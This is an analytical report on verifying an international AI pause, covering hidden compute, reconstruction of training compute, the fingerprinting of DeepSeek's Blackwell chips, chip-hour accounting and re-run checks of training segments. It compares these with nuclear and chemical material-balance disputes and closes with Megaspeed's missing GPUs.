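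MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a change to close this gap. Registration would also be compulsory above 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. An owner could then keep at most nine unregistered H200s, which have 141 gigabytes each. Using a simulation, MIRI calculates that with this change, secretly training a frontier-scale model would cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit all of these sites, which would number in the tens of thousands.

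MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret. The staffing table supports this. Even if each of 5,000 technicians had only a 0.1% chance of reporting the operation within a year, at least one almost certainly would. However, the simulation extrapolates from published experiments to much larger scales, and a more efficient way of training over slow connections would reduce the number of sites.

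Sites too small to detect will also be able to hold more computing power over time. Each year, chips perform about 1.6 times as many operations per watt as the year before, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If satellites can find sites only down to 10 megawatts, and that much power supports 10,000 H100e today, then at that rate a site just under the limit could hold about 40,000 in three years. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to train a model with a given ability. An agreement would have to keep lowering its threshold for training compute while the largest undetectable cluster kept growing.

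### How much could China hide?

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, has estimated how much computing power could escape an agreement between the United States and China. The estimate accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario the group published in July 2026 in which the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Under Plan A, the group's recommended policies, the governments would locate existing chips, control the supply of new ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can audit.

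The group estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, measured at the start of the deal, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80% interval, and the group puts the chance of more than 1.4% at one in ten. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and runs the effort competently, and that the United States carries out its side of Plan A competently.

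In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the interval is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The group's central estimate was about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that the United States later finds the project. The secret project in the scenario has about 500,000 H100e, which would still be half the size of the largest AI data centres of late 2026.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, argues that most chips are in data centres too big to hide, and that the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead investigators to most of the rest. Alexander puts the traceable share at 98.5%. The group calculates that a project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

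Smuggling is the best available check on these numbers, and it suggests treating them with caution. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world total. The bottom of its range, 290,000, is about 1.4% of the total, which matches the top of the AI Futures Project's interval. The comparison is not quite fair, because export controls had few inspectors and China had not agreed to declare anything. Many smuggled chips are also probably in commercial data centres that China could declare without difficulty. Even so, smugglers have probably already moved a larger share than the AI Futures Project expects a government could hide, so its low estimate depends heavily on American investigators doing much better than they have so far.

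A longer head start would also help China. At recent growth rates, chips from the latest year make up 60% of the total, and chips from the latest two years make up 84%. A project that began diverting new chips two years before the deal, rather than one, would therefore have only 40% more to draw from.

Some critics accept the estimate but doubt that a small share is harmless. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader argued that researchers who can publish freely will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to make modest hardware dangerous. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, which a hidden project would lack. Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress while letting declared computing power grow, which keeps a hidden cluster small by comparison but makes any algorithmic discovery more valuable to its owner. If an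 agreement froze or dismantled the world's chips, as MIRI would prefer, the same hidden cluster would be a much larger share of what remained.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects to the assumption that Plan A would be carried out competently. The plan needs declarations and new monitoring equipment covering about 99% of the world's AI computing power within roughly three years. Yet the group's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Both governments would still have to trust the baseline declarations, the inspectors and the equipment. Friedman would begin with narrower obligations and limited inspections. This is a strong objection to the timetable, but it doesn't show the estimate is wrong for a well-run search.

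Friedman also cites the group's estimate of a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. By this estimate, the deal has nearly an even chance of failing before a hidden project could become decisive.

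## Checking what models a developer holds

An inspector who had found every data centre in a country would still not know which AI models the owners had trained. A model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone with access to the file can copy it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion weights, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. At one byte each, they fit on a single drive as a 1.6-terabyte file, which takes about 27 minutes to copy at a gigabyte a second. Copying leaves no mark on the original, so an inspector who finds one copy cannot tell from it how many others exist.

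Among weapons, the closest parallel to a stored AI model is a biological seed stock. A laboratory can grow a large quantity of a bacterium from one frozen vial, so the amount in the freezer is a poor guide to how much it could produce. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, allows germs and toxins for peaceful purposes, and vaccine makers use many of the same organisms and fermenters that a weapons programme would. The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for years after joining. Governments began negotiating an inspection system in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that visits would miss cheats while exposing biodefence work and companies' secrets, and the convention still has no inspectors.

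Model weights are even easier to copy than bacteria are to grow, but much harder to make in the first place. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, so inspectors can check the training even though they can't count copies of the weights.

### Two ways to reconstruct training compute

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from the hardware or from the model itself:

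training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Parameters are the numbers in the weights. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only these active parameters.

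DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is a useful historical case because DeepSeek published figures for both methods. It has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. DeepSeek's paper, as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), reports 2.788 million GPU-hours for the full training. An H800 peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so at full speed the chips would have performed:

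2.788 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ = about 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The two results agree if utilisation was 33%. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the chips' peak speed is twice as high, and utilisation would be about 17% of that higher peak. Both figures are plausible. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for this kind of training on H800s.

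This test is loose because the same GPU-hours fit any total between 1.5 and 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, depending on the utilisation within that range and which peak speed is used. It would expose a false claim only if the claim was wrong by a factor of two or more. It does catch gross errors, such as a statement included in *DeepResearchEval* that V3's training took 2,788 million GPU-hours, which is a thousand times too many and would imply a utilisation of 0.03%. All the inputs also came from DeepSeek, apart from the parameter count, which anyone can check in the published weights, so a developer that wanted to mislead could choose figures that agree.

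The second formula is more useful for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. LabIndex's *DeepSeek V4* lists the model as having 49 billion active parameters and being trained on 33 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 3% below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at which the EU's rules require notification. The formula leaves out any later training to improve the model's answers and some of the computation for handling long texts, so the true total could easily exceed the threshold.

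Even a perfect reconstruction covers only one training run. V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours could be 2,000 chips running for 58 days or 20,000 chips running for less than six, and the total doesn't show what else DeepSeek trained. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax in slightly later periods. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, V3's run would imply 12 to 29 million GPU-hours of research in total. This is only a rough guide, because the percentages measure money rather than operations. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% if one family of video models, whose training cost is very uncertain, is excluded.

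### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

Many people doubted that DeepSeek had used so little hardware. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. That many chips could have done the V3 run in 56 hours, so SemiAnalysis and DeepSeek could both have been right.

The argument then moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which cannot be exported to China without a US licence. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells to develop its next model. It said the chips had passed inspection in data centres abroad before the equipment was dismantled and shipped to China (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says*, 2025). The report cited six unnamed sources and put the number of chips at "several thousand", and Nvidia called such reports far-fetched (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia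 decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*). In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained the model on Blackwells (TBPN Digest, *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). A US panel later approved putting DeepSeek on an export blacklist, but by mid-June the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026).

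None of those accusations came with technical evidence. In November 2026 the research group UnemploymentLabs supplied some from the models' weights. Before training starts, software fills a model with random numbers, and the GPU divides this work among its processor cores. The number of cores affects where each random number ends up, and traces of the pattern survive training. The researchers regenerated the starting numbers for different hardware and looked for a match with the published weights. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* reports that the match broke down when they changed the number of cores.

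The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched Blackwell chips with 148 cores, and V4-Pro matched those with 152. The researchers also reproduced the pattern for V4-Flash on a physical Blackwell. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports similar matches for four models from three other Chinese companies. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* reports that the group also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had named their chips, and it was right every time. A method that was wrong 12% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 24 right, so this is good but not conclusive evidence that the method is reliable.

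This is strong evidence that someone used Blackwells to create DeepSeek's starting weights. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek used them for all of the training, and no evidence that the chips were in China, because a Blackwell in Malaysia would leave the same pattern. Renting one there appears to be legal for a Chinese company. UnemploymentLabs acknowledges all of this. The method also cannot settle the older argument, because the H800, which Nvidia could once sell to China, leaves the same pattern as the H100, which it could not (Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*).

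The group also estimated that five of the training runs together needed about 12,000 Blackwells, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. It calculated this from the size of the models and their training data, and from assumptions about duration and efficiency. This calculation reverses the second formula, so it isn't an independent check on the compute. The researchers also say they are not confident in the estimate.

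### What developers disclose

The fingerprint works only on published weights, and both formulas need figures that many developers withhold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally do not publish the number of parameters, training tokens or GPU-hours for their leading models. Open-weight developers reveal more, but not consistently. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* reports that more than 40% of the models it examined have no public information about the chips used to train them.

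Investors have obtained more information from developers than regulators have. MiniMax disclosed that it spent $141 million on computing for research over a year, and Z.ai $216 million, because both were about to sell shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu based their estimates on those documents and expect more disclosures from future share sales by OpenAI and Anthropic. But a prospectus gives a total in dollars, and nobody could work out from it which models the money produced.

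Outsiders mostly learn about unreleased models when a developer has something to announce. In July 2025 OpenAI said that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it would not release anything with that ability for months. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or training compute. No current disclosure, including the risk summaries that California collects, amounts to an inventory of a developer's models.

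### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting approaches the problem from the hardware. If inspectors know how many chips a developer has, they know how many chip-hours were available, and the developer has to explain how it used them. Suppose a company has 10,000 H100s. In 30 days they provide 7.2 million chip-hours:

| Declared use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Serving users | 4,300,000 |
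| One large training run | 1,800,000 |
| Smaller experiments | 500,000 |
| Repairs and idle time | 300,000 |
| Unexplained | 300,000 |

Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take more than nine months of the unexplained chip-hours, and the model would probably be out of date by then. The same percentage is much less reassuring for a larger fleet. With a million chips, the unexplained 4% would be 30 million chip-hours a month, enough to train V3 ten times.

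The balance is accurate only if its entries are, and an entry can be false in two ways. The chips may have been doing something other than the declared job, or the job may have needed fewer hours than the developer claims. The second is harder to detect. If DeepSeek had trained V3 at 40% utilisation and reported 33%, training would have taken about 2.3 million GPU-hours, and the other 480,000 declared hours could have been used for something else. Inspectors would therefore need to know how efficiently each job could have run. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

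Checking the largest entry, serving users, appears to need little hardware. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that recording the chip type, the software and the number of simultaneous requests makes reruns identical on Nvidia hardware, if the software avoids certain operations whose order varies. The inspector needs only a random sample, so tens to hundreds of ordinary processors would be enough however much the operator produces.

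Electrical measurements could test a claim that chips were idle or serving users rather than training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clipped a sensor around a GPU's power cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A statistical model fitted only to permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the short windows in which the GPU was training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training interleaved with declared work, usually within about three seconds. This is a better result than *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggested in 2024, when it called such classification "likely difficult".

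The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but at that rate the company with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips raising alarms at the same time, since a large training run needs that many chips. A more basic problem is that the operator supplies the examples of permitted work, and Kimpson found that incomplete or corrupt examples can undermine the method.

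Inspectors could also make some chips unsuitable for training by limiting how fast each group of chips can send data. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, whereas answers to users are mostly short texts. At a limit of 10 megabytes a second, an update to a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take 28 hours to send. Developers are learning to train with smaller and less frequent updates, which would make the limit less effective, and inspectors would still need to guard the groups' cables.

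### Re-running parts of a training run

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check the training entries. Chips would occasionally store a short code computed from the weights they were working on, and developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would then examine a sample of chips and re-run parts of the training to test whether the records were true.

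An inspector can't just repeat the whole run and compare the results, because two honest runs that begin from different random numbers end with different weights. But a short segment that starts from a saved state and uses the same data in the same order gives almost the same result each time. The check therefore goes as follows:

1. The developer saves the state of the model at regular intervals and publishes a cryptographic commitment to the records.
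2. When the run is over, the inspector draws some segments at random.
3. The developer provides the starting state, data and final weights of each, and the inspector checks them against the commitment.
4. The inspector re-runs the segments and compares the weights, with some tolerance for rounding.

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works on three kinds of small neural network. Their main experiment had 1,620 training runs, some honest and some not, and the inspector re-ran ten segments of each. The check rejected every run in which the trainer had corrupted the data or tampered with the updates throughout, since any segment would reveal that. Runs that skipped part of the training were harder to catch. If a share s of the training was skipped and the inspector draws k segments, the chance of missing the forgery is about (1 − s)^k.

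| Share of the training that never took place | Forgeries accepted in the test | Expected with 10 segments | Segments needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 0.1% | 5 |
| 30% | 2–4% | 3% | 9 |
| 10% | 31–47% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | not tested | 90% | 299 |

This kind of forgery matters most for compute accounting, because an operator who records training that never happened can use those chip-hours for something else. Forging ten per cent of V3's run would free about 280,000 GPU-hours. Catching it need not take much compute. If DeepSeek had divided the run into 10,000 segments, re-running 29 of them would have taken about 8,000 GPU-hours, or 0.3% of the total. Storage might be a bigger burden, since 10,000 copies of V4-Pro's weights would fill at least 16 petabytes. The developer could store less if inspectors drew segments as the run proceeded, but Nguyen and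 colleagues warn that a developer who knows when the last draw has taken place can safely forge the rest.

Re-running segments wrongly rejected no honest runs for two of the networks and about 3% for the third, an image classifier whose calculations do not repeat exactly on a GPU. Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect forgeries without re-running anything, using statistics that the trainer reported at each step. For partly missing runs, this method was barely better than chance.

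These results fall short of a usable inspection for several reasons. The largest network tested had about 500,000 parameters, and V4-Pro has three million times as many. The full procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because the inspector trained a reference model to set the tolerance, which would be infeasible for a frontier run. The test did not require the segments to form one continuous run ending in the submitted model. The forgery attempts were also unsophisticated. Earlier research found ways to construct false training records that pass this sort of check with less computation than honest training, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test those.

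The pilots Amodo and Lucid Computing were running in 2026, with network taps and data-centre chips, are closer to real conditions. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose replacing developers' self-reports with zero-knowledge proofs about the training run. They think a deployable proof of concept is about three years away and list 13 problems to solve first.

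### What the accounts miss

**Stolen weights.** A thief needs storage to keep a model and only a few chips to use it. At one byte per parameter, V4-Flash would fit in the memory of three H200s. The developer's compute accounts would still balance after the theft, because its chips did exactly the work it declared. Network taps might record the file leaving, but not if someone carried it out on a drive. If the thief later published a modified version, investigators might trace its origin, but they would have nothing to test if the thief kept the model private. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* tests whether weights and behaviour can show which released models descend from which others.

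**Models from before the baseline.** Accounting can start only when inspectors begin to record what the chips are doing, and by then a developer may have years of models in storage. Inspectors could ask the developer to commit to a list of all its existing weight files, but the developer could leave a model off the list, as a state could with a warhead. Inspectors could also compare the list with old job records and electricity bills, but the developer controls the job records. A finished training run also leaves no lasting physical trace in a chip, whereas neutrons do leave one in a reactor's graphite.

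**Models that need little compute.** Baker and colleagues designed their system for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. A developer can do a lot with less, especially through distillation, which means training an existing model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for distillation. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens, training a model with 49 billion active parameters on all of them once would take about 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 5,300 hours on one H100. The unexplained hours in the example above would be enough to do this more than 50 times in one month. The developer would still need a capable model to start from, but it could download one with open weights.

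## Deciding what a discrepancy means

The accounts of a large stock almost never balance exactly. The compute accounts of the company with 10,000 chips left 300,000 chip-hours a month unexplained, and did not show whether they had gone into a secret model or into badly logged repairs. Inspectors of nuclear and chemical weapons have had to interpret gaps like this for decades, and governments that misread one in Iraq used it to help justify a war.

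### The material balance

A material balance compares the stock that should be present with the stock that inspectors measure:

gap = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and ends with a measured 103 kg. It should have 110 kg, so the gap is 7 kg. Nuclear accountants call this "material unaccounted for".

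Measurement error is the most common cause of a discrepancy. By 1994 about 70 kg of plutonium had collected as dust inside the equipment of a Japanese fuel factory at Tokai, where instruments could not measure it accurately. The operator took the equipment apart and cleaned it, and by late 1996 the discrepancy was below 10 kg.

Lost or poorly kept records can have the same effect. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published a balance for all 111.4 tonnes of plutonium the country had ever acquired. It could attribute about 2.8 tonnes only to measurement errors, spills and poor bookkeeping. That is enough for 350 warheads at 8 kg each, but hardly anyone took it as evidence of a secret arsenal.

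Material may also have left the stock without anyone recording it. At Sellafield in England, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 160 kg of plutonium onto the floor of a sealed room for at least eight months before staff found it in April 2005. A mismatch in the plant's accounts was one of the first signs of the leak.

The remaining possibility is that someone is hiding the material. The size of a gap is a poor guide to whether this has happened, because measurement errors are larger at bigger plants. If the plant in the example measures its 800 kg to within 0.5%, its typical error is 4 kg. The table shows what happens if inspectors raise an alarm at different gap sizes.

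| Gap that triggers an alarm | False alarms per 100 honest balances | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 kg | 5 | 64% |
| 8 kg | 2 | 50% |
| 12 kg | 0.1 | 16% |

A plant that handles ten times as much material has a typical error of 40 kg, so inspectors couldn't distinguish a loss of 8 kg from ordinary error. They have to rely more on seals and cameras there. They should also be wary of an operator whose books always balance perfectly, since that operator is probably adjusting them.

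Chips are whole objects with serial numbers, so a careful count should have almost no measurement error. A gap of thousands of chips therefore points to a problem with the records, the inspectors' access or the owner.

### How earlier disputes ended

| Case | Declared or recorded stock | Gap | Access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1991 | Highly enriched uranium, in a confidential amount; later, six dismantled bombs | Uranium-235 entering a plant did not match its product and waste | Sites, operating logs and staff | IAEA accepted the inventory |
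| North Korea, 1992 | About 90 g of plutonium | Unknown; possibly 10 kg or more | Declared plants, but not two suspected waste sites | Never resolved; first nuclear test in 2006 |
| Iraq, after 1991 | 19,500 chemical bombs said to have been used in war | 6,500 bombs, with about 1,000 tonnes of agent | Often obstructed to 1998, none until late 2002, then broad | No stockpiles found |
| Syria, 2013 | About 1,300 tonnes of chemicals | Some 2,000 bombs, and unexplained traces of agents | Limited under Assad, much wider since 2025 | Investigation continues |
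| Iran, 2025 | 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% | The whole amount is unverified | None at the bombed enrichment sites | Unresolved in late 2026 |
| Megaspeed, 2025 | At least 136,000 GPUs in customs records | About 50,000 | Data centres and some warehouses | Trade restrictions; no charges disclosed |

South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, but it did not admit to having had them until March 1993. By then, IAEA inspectors had found that the uranium-235 accounts for its pilot enrichment plant did not balance, which could have meant a hidden reserve. South Africa gave them the plant's daily operating logs, let them visit sites they asked about and made former staff available. The logs explained the difference, and they were persuasive because operators had written them over many years to run the plant. A forger would have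 had to make thousands of entries agree with one another and with the waste. In 1993 the agency reported no sign that the inventory was incomplete, but it did not reach its broader conclusion that the country had no undeclared nuclear material until about 2010.

North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990. Inspectors tested this by dating the plutonium. Plutonium-241 turns into americium-241 at about 5% a year, and reprocessing removes the americium. The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is therefore about 0.05 one year after separation, 0.10 after two years and 0.16 after three. One separation should have left plutonium of a single age, but the inspectors' samples pointed to at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

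This proved that the declaration was false, but it did not show how much plutonium was missing, because wipes from a glove box can date the work done there but can't measure how many kilograms were handled. Inspecting two suspected waste stores could have narrowed the estimate. The IAEA demanded to see them in February 1993, and in March North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. The next year it unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the remaining evidence.

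### Iraq: unaccounted for, and absent

Nobody had seen Iraq's 6,500 missing chemical bombs; they were inferred from a difference between two records. Iraq had told UN inspectors that its air force used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an air force document put the number at 13,000. If only 13,000 had been used, another 6,500 should still have existed.

Hans Blix, who led the inspections, reported the discrepancy to the UN Security Council in January 2003. In February he warned about the 1,000 tonnes of agent, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," but added that the possibility could not be excluded either. But US intelligence agencies had already judged in October 2002 that Iraq probably had between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical agents.

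After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team of more than 1,000 people, searched the country with no government to obstruct it. It found some old, decayed munitions but no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, with few records and no inspectors present. Iraqi scientists also told the group that they had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces and had not disclosed it because they were afraid.

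The suspicion was still reasonable, because Iraq had concealed weapons from inspectors in 1991 and until 1995 had denied making biological weapons. After those lies, inspectors had little reason to believe even its true statements without physical proof, and Iraq had destroyed much of that proof along with the weapons. Some of the proof could still be recovered. In early 2003 inspectors dug up a site where Iraq said it had destroyed 157 biological bombs, and they eventually accounted for most of them before war interrupted the work.

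### Syria: a gap that was real

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, oversaw the removal and destruction of the declared chemicals. Its inspectors then found traces of agents that the declaration did not account for, and Syria repeatedly amended it. Syria also said it had converted about 2,000 chemical bombs to conventional use but never proved it.

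Syria's case resembles Iraq's in that bombs were missing and the government was known to have lied. But in 2017 Syrian forces used sarin again, according to UN and OPCW investigators. Impurities in samples from the town of Khan Shaykhun matched a precursor from Syria's own stockpile, so Syria had either kept some of its chemicals or made more by the same process. This evidence of use showed that some of the undeclared capability existed, which the accounts could not show.

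After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government invited OPCW inspectors in. The OPCW said it had information on more than 100 other sites that might have been involved in the chemical weapons program, almost four times the number Assad had declared. By late 2025 its teams had visited about 20, taken samples, interviewed former staff and collected thousands of documents. Some of the suspected sites may be empty, so the figure of 100 is not a count of weapons stores. Israel also bombed suspected chemical sites in the days after Assad's fall, which may have destroyed weapons without any record and made a stockpile that was already hard to account for even harder to verify.

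### Iran: a balance with no closing measurement

Inspectors have been unable to measure Iran's stock of enriched uranium since June 2025, so they have not established that any is missing. The IAEA's quarterly report put the stock enriched up to 60% at 408.6 kg on 17 May 2025. Allowing for production until Israel attacked on 13 June, the agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, which after further enrichment would be enough for about ten weapons at the agency's planning figure of 25 kg each.

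IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Inspectors had missed about 17 of these checks by 13 November 2026, when the agency circulated its latest report. They also could not locate another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

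The uranium may be still in storage, buried under rubble, damaged or moved elsewhere. Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026), a Reuters story, says that the agency and Western governments believe most of it survived. Some of it had been in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and satellite images later showed regular traffic at the entrance. The traffic could be related to repairs, guards or the uranium, but the images do not show which.

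Iran's safeguards agreement requires a special report on the location and condition of its nuclear material, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade* (2025). Iran has said that normal safeguards are "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while it is under threat. A new war with the United States and Israel began in late February 2026. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, and inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant that month, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

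How much the refusal should count against Iran depends on how often an innocent state would refuse too. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a state is cheating, and that a cheat would refuse inspectors 90% of the time. If an innocent state would refuse only 5% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of cheating to 95%. If an innocent state that feared another bombing would refuse 60% of the time, the chance rises only to 60%. Iran has an obvious reason to hide the location of its uranium from countries that have attacked it twice, whatever it plans to do with the material. Its refusal is therefore weaker evidence of a weapons project than North Korea's was in 1993, although it leaves inspectors knowing just as little.

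The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that it is "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". He was describing what inspectors know, not accusing Iran of moving the uranium.

### Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, has the largest known gap in any account of AI hardware. Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia show that it imported at least 136,000 GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, according to Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Epoch AI, citing the same investigation, reports that Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs on its visits to Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed has not said how many GPUs it owns.

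An error in the import figure could explain part of the gap. Customs forms record shipments, which analysts have to convert into GPU counts. If they assumed eight GPUs per server, the true average would have to be about five to explain the whole gap, which is unlikely for machines of this kind. Double counting seems more plausible, because a server that entered Malaysia and then moved to Indonesia would appear in both countries' import records.

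Timing could explain more of the gap. Malaysian records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors in November 2025 alone, according to Bloomberg reporting in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. Nvidia announced in the middle of that month that everything was in place. If Nvidia's visits came before any of those chips arrived, the gap falls to about 32,500.

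The chips may also have been in storage. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had found the missing hardware when it checked additional warehouses, but it would not say how many chips it found. At 72 GPUs per rack, 50,000 GPUs would fill about 700 racks, which could fit in warehouses. A letter from Senator Cotton's office cites a report that US officials found restricted chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Storage is expensive, though. If a chip has a useful life of five years, storing it for six months wastes a tenth of that life. For hardware that Epoch AI values at $1.7 billion, the loss would be about $170 million.

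An investigator should draw up a separate balance for each type of chip, because a surplus of one type can hide part of a shortfall in another. More than half of Megaspeed's imports were from the new Blackwell generation, yet Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells at the data centres, according to MEXC's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. If "more than half" refers to the number of chips, Megaspeed imported over 68,000 Blackwells and fewer than 68,000 older chips. If 5,000 of the 86,000 catalogued chips were Blackwells, the other 81,000 would have been older chips, at least 13,000 more than the customs records show. The Blackwell gap would then be above 63,000, and the surplus of older chips would hide part of it in the total. If "more than half" refers to value, the number of older chips catalogued may roughly match the number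 imported.

The catalogue covered 12 facilities belonging to eight operators in three countries, but two of those operators told Bloomberg that they did not have Megaspeed's hardware. If they were right, the true gap is larger than 50,000.

Megaspeed could also have sold chips lawfully to someone else in the region, or sent them to China. The rack of Nvidia chips that Gigabyte assembled and shipped to a Malaysian customer, later found in a Shanghai data centre, lends some support to the second possibility. Hospodářské noviny's *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji* reports that the data centre has links to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, and that the company using the equipment has ties to Megaspeed. The company describes those ties as ordinary business. But the rack held only 72 chips, about 0.14% of the gap.

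Reuters found $13.3 billion of contracts and other agreements for restricted hardware in Megaspeed's documents, nearly three times the value of its recorded imports. But an order, a deposit and a loan may all be for the same servers, and Mediafax's *Afaceri de 13,3 miliarde de dolari cu tehnologie Nvidia* notes that the documents do not prove that any equipment went to China illegally.

### What the companies and governments say

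Megaspeed denies diverting chips. It says that inspections by the US and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no violations, according to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*. On 12 November 2026, Megaspeed announced that it had hired a US law firm to inventory all its GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

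Nvidia has become less certain over time. In November 2025 it said the chips were where they were supposed to be. A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating. He added, "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

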